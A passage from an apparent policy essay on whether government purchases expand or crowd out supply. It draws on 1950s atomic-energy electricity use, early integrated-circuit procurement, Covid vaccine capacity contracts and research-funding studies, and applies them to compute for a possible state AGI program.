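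APS's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* calculates that Oak Ridge, the Manhattan Project's enrichment site in Tennessee, used about 0.9% of the nation's electricity in August 1945. People often exaggerate the project's wartime use. Kenneth Nichols, one of its senior officers, claimed that it used a seventh of the nation's electricity. He may have been comparing Oak Ridge with its local supplier, the Tennessee Valley Authority, since the site's full load of 310 megawatts was about an eighth of the supplier's capacity. The regional share still matters because a single site can strain its local grid while using hardly any of the country's power.

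The atomic weapons program used a large share of American electricity in the 1950s. Its facilities used at least 2.5% in 1953, according to American Heritage. *Dark Sun*, Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, puts the Atomic Energy Commission's share at 6.7% by 1957, or nearly 5 gigawatts around the clock. National generation grew from roughly 450 billion kilowatt-hours to roughly 635 billion over those four years, and the commission took at most about a sixth of the increase. Growth this fast made the program much easier to absorb than it would be on today's grid.

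The power came partly from new plants that private companies built for the purpose. In August 1952 the commission chose a site near Portsmouth, Ohio, for the last of its three diffusion plants. Two months later, utilities in the region set up the Ohio Valley Electric Corporation (OVEC) to supply it, and they signed power agreements with the commission. The new company built two coal plants:

| | Capacity | First units | Customer today |
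| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clifty Creek, Indiana | 1,300 megawatts | five units in 1955, the sixth in 1956 | the sponsoring utilities |
| Kyger Creek, Ohio | 1,085 megawatts | 1955 | the sponsoring utilities |

OVEC's power plants were the largest private industry had ever built, according to the company. Together they had about 2.4 gigawatts of capacity, not far below the 3 gigawatts the example order would need. They opened within three to four years of the company's founding. The enrichment plant was finished in March 1956, six months early, according to *Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, a timeline on the website GlobalSecurity.

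The agreement to supply the enrichment plant lasted until 2003, and the utilities have used the electricity since then. The government's long purchase commitment therefore added power plants that outlasted the original need by decades. SoftBank now plans to build a gas plant on the same land near Portsmouth. GE Vernova expects to start shipping equipment for it in volume only in 2028 and 2029, whereas the utilities of the 1950s could have an entire coal plant running in that amount of time.

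Some other customers probably did go without, at least for a while. The first enrichment equipment at Portsmouth started running in September 1954, before the new coal plants opened, so it must have used power from existing plants. A later lawsuit gives a clearer example from Tennessee. The TVA was supplying about a gigawatt to the commission's enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and wanted to build a 450-megawatt plant to meet growing demand around Memphis, but Congress refused to fund it in 1952, according to the court opinion on Midpage.

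The Eisenhower administration preferred private or local power companies. In November 1954, the commission signed a contract for a private company to build a large plant at West Memphis, Arkansas (Madden, 1959, *Mississippi Valley Generating Co. v. United States*). The government cancelled it the next year during a dispute over a conflict of interest, and Memphis built its own plant, which opened in 1959. Customers there don't seem to have lost electricity in the meantime, but the new plant opened seven years after Congress had turned down the first one, a delay caused mostly by politics.

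The commission also competed for materials. Rhodes writes that its new complexes took more than 11% of a year's American nickel output, 34% of the stainless steel and 33% of the hydrofluoric acid. These figures don't show how much of each material came from new production. The steel percentage could be the same whether mills ran extra shifts for the commission or turned away other customers.

The government's uranium purchases displaced no private buyers, because no private company wanted to buy uranium until nuclear power plants became a business in the 1960s. According to Rhodes, the Atomic Energy Commission's capital investment reached almost $9 billion by 1955, more than that of General Motors, the two largest steel companies, Alcoa, DuPont and Goodyear combined. By contrast, an Apollo-sized program today would spend about a third as much as four private companies combined.

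### Integrated circuits for missiles and moon landings

The strongest historical case that state purchases expand supply comes from the chip industry. An integrated circuit combines several transistors and their wiring on a single piece of silicon. Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor developed the first ones around 1960, largely with their own money, but the early circuits cost much more than equivalent separate transistors. The military and NASA paid the higher price because they needed computers small and light enough to fly. The guidance system of the Minuteman II missile used circuits from Texas Instruments, and the Apollo spacecraft's computer used a Fairchild design.

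John Tilton's 1971 study of the semiconductor industry, *International Diffusion of Technology*, gives sales, government purchases and average prices. Dividing sales by average price gives the approximate number of circuits sold.

| | Sales | Bought by the government | Average price | Circuits sold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1962 | $4 million | 100% | $50.00 | 80,000 |
| 1963 | $16 million | 94% | $31.60 | 510,000 |
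| 1964 | $41 million | 85% | $18.50 | 2.2 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | 72% | $8.33 | 9.5 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | 53% | $5.05 | 29 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | 43% | $3.32 | 69 million |
| 1968 | $312 million | 37% | $2.33 | 134 million |

Apollo and the Minuteman missile program account for much of the government's share. By a common estimate, Apollo took about 60% of the integrated circuits American companies made in 1963. Chris Miller writes in *Chip War* (2022) that Minuteman bought a fifth of the integrated circuits sold in 1965, and that Fairchild cut its price to NASA from $120 a circuit in December 1961 to $15 by October 1962.

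The U.S. government spent about $400 million on integrated circuits from 1962 to 1968. Private customers bought none in 1962, but by 1968 they were spending nearly $200 million a year on them. The government's purchases left hardly any other buyers short, because other customers did not yet want the circuits at that price.

Government purchases were only part of the reason prices fell. Average prices also fell because new civilian customers bought cheaper circuits that didn't have to withstand a rocket launch. But circuits were also becoming more complex, so the price of a given amount of computing fell faster than the averages. Fairchild also cut its prices to civilian customers sharply in the mid-1960s, sometimes below its costs at the time, because it expected high volumes to bring those costs down. It could take this risk partly because government orders had already given it a production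 line and some experience.

Manufacturers' costs often fall by a similar percentage each time their cumulative output doubles. In Tilton's figures, cumulative output doubled between 11 and 12 times from 1962 to 1968, and the price fell by about 23% per doubling. The government was the only buyer during the first doublings, which took the least time and money.

A state order today would come much later in this process, because private buyers are already paying for the doublings in output that the government once had to pay for. If the industry has already made 20 million comparable accelerators, one million more would be only about 7% of a doubling and, at the 1960s rate, would lower costs by less than 2%.

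The 1960s case is a better guide to products that have no large market yet, such as the first advanced geothermal plants or small reactors. It may also apply to a newcomer like Intel, whose most advanced process has few outside customers. Early government orders could help such a supplier learn, and would displace few private buyers until its process was good enough to attract them.

### Covid vaccines and the order queue

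In 2020 governments faced a shortage of Covid-19 vaccines, and both the vaccines and the factories to make them were new. The United States paid companies to set up manufacturing before regulators had approved the vaccines. Regulators authorized the first ones in December 2020, about seven months after the American program began, and by the end of 2021 manufacturers worldwide had made about 11 billion doses.

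Many governments bought COVID-19 vaccine doses, but some economists wanted them to buy factory capacity. *Market Design to Accelerate COVID-19 Vaccine Supply* (Castillo, Ahuja, Athey and colleagues, Science, 2021) gives their reasons. As with accelerators, an order for doses may only lengthen the queue, while a capacity contract can get orders filled faster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company makes 100 million doses a month and has orders for 600 million. A government then orders 300 million more. If capacity doesn't change, the earlier customers get their last doses in month six and the government gets its last in month nine. If the government also pays for production lines that make another 50 million doses a month from the start, the earlier customers get their last doses in month four and the government in month six. If the government instead uses its power to go to the front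 of the queue without adding capacity, it has all its doses in month three, and the earlier customers wait until month nine for their last ones.

Castillo and colleagues estimated that capacity for 3 billion courses of vaccine a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or more than $5,800 per course. Capacity for another billion courses a year would have brought forward widespread immunization by more than four months and been worth $576 to $989 per course. Buyers were paying $6 to $40 per course, so producers could collect only a small part of that benefit. These estimates depend on the value of ending the pandemic sooner, which is much easier to agree on than the value of training an AI model sooner.

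Vaccine makers also needed inputs that other drug makers were using, and people with thyroid eye disease were among those who could lose out. In this condition the immune system attacks the tissue behind the eyes, which can cause double vision and sometimes threatens sight. The first approved drug for it, Tepezza, came on the market in January 2020. Its maker, Horizon Therapeutics, relied on the contract manufacturer Catalent to fill and finish the vials. In December 2020 Horizon announced that Catalent had to give Tepezza's production slots to Covid vaccines that the government had ordered under the Defense Production Act.

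Sales of Tepezza fell from about $344 million in the last quarter of 2020 to about $2 million in the first quarter of 2021. A full treatment takes eight infusions, three weeks apart, so some patients had to stop partway through. Supplies resumed in April 2021, after regulators approved a change that let Horizon get more vials from each production slot. Sales recovered to about $453 million in the second quarter.

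Most people would probably accept that trade, given how many lives the vaccines saved. The government paid for new vaccine capacity and the program added supply overall, but it still took slots from other products because vial-filling lines were scarce that winter. Horizon's solution was to get a larger yield from each slot, similar to what the busiest aircraft plants did in 1942.

Phone makers are in a similar position to Horizon because they share TSMC's N3 lines with AI companies and could lose wafers on short notice if the government could claim priority there. But a phone maker can use an older chip, whereas Tepezza's patients had no other approved drug. AI companies, like those patients, have no good substitute.

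Vaccines also differ from accelerators in two ways that made the vaccine shortage easier to end. Companies could convert existing drug plants and share production with other manufacturers, sometimes within months, while moving a chip design to another company's fab takes years. A person also needs only a few doses, so eventually everyone who wanted a vaccine could have one. Many countries went from shortage to surplus during 2021. Demand for compute has no obvious limit, and a company that gets more accelerators can usually find more work for them.

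### Public money for research

At first sight, the evidence on state-funded research is the least encouraging for the expansion view. Most research spending pays salaries, and the supply of scientists and engineers can't grow quickly because training them takes years, so extra government spending bids up their pay. In 1998, the economist Austan Goolsbee used survey data on wages to examine whether American research policy mainly benefits these workers. He found that federal research spending raised scientists' incomes significantly, above all in defense-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering.

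He concluded that the usual estimates of how much research such spending produces might be 30% to 50% too high. Companies that received no federal money also had to pay the higher salaries, so they could afford less research. This is the result the formula for the added share gives when supply elasticity is low.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, by Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, reaches a more hopeful conclusion using data on industries in rich countries and on French companies. Governments tend to support industries that are already doing well, which would make public money look more effective than it is. The study therefore uses changes in defense research budgets, which depend largely on military and political events. When government-funded research in an industry rose 10%, companies in it increased their own research spending by 4% to 6%, depending on the version of the paper.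 The companies also employed more research staff, so the increase was not just higher pay.

The two findings differ mainly because the studies compare different things. Goolsbee looks at how scientists' wages across the country change with total public spending. Moretti and colleagues ask whether industries that receive more public money do more private research than those that receive less. An industry can hire engineers from other industries, and those hires would count as growth in the second study even if the country had no more engineers than before. The same caution applies to Ilzetzki's comparison between aircraft lines.

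Many companies can also use the same research discovery, and a defense project that solves a problem in materials or electronics can make further private research more profitable. Hardware lacks this benefit because two users can't run different jobs on the same part of an accelerator at the same time. A state program that bought existing accelerators would leave private laboratories with less compute. It could make up for that only by publishing methods or sharing models that made their remaining compute more useful, and a secret program could share very little.

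A state AGI program would need researchers as well as hardware, and Goolsbee's result applies to them directly. Few people have trained models at the largest scale, and most of them work for companies the program would compete with. More money would raise their pay immediately, but their number could grow only as fast as universities and companies could train new ones.
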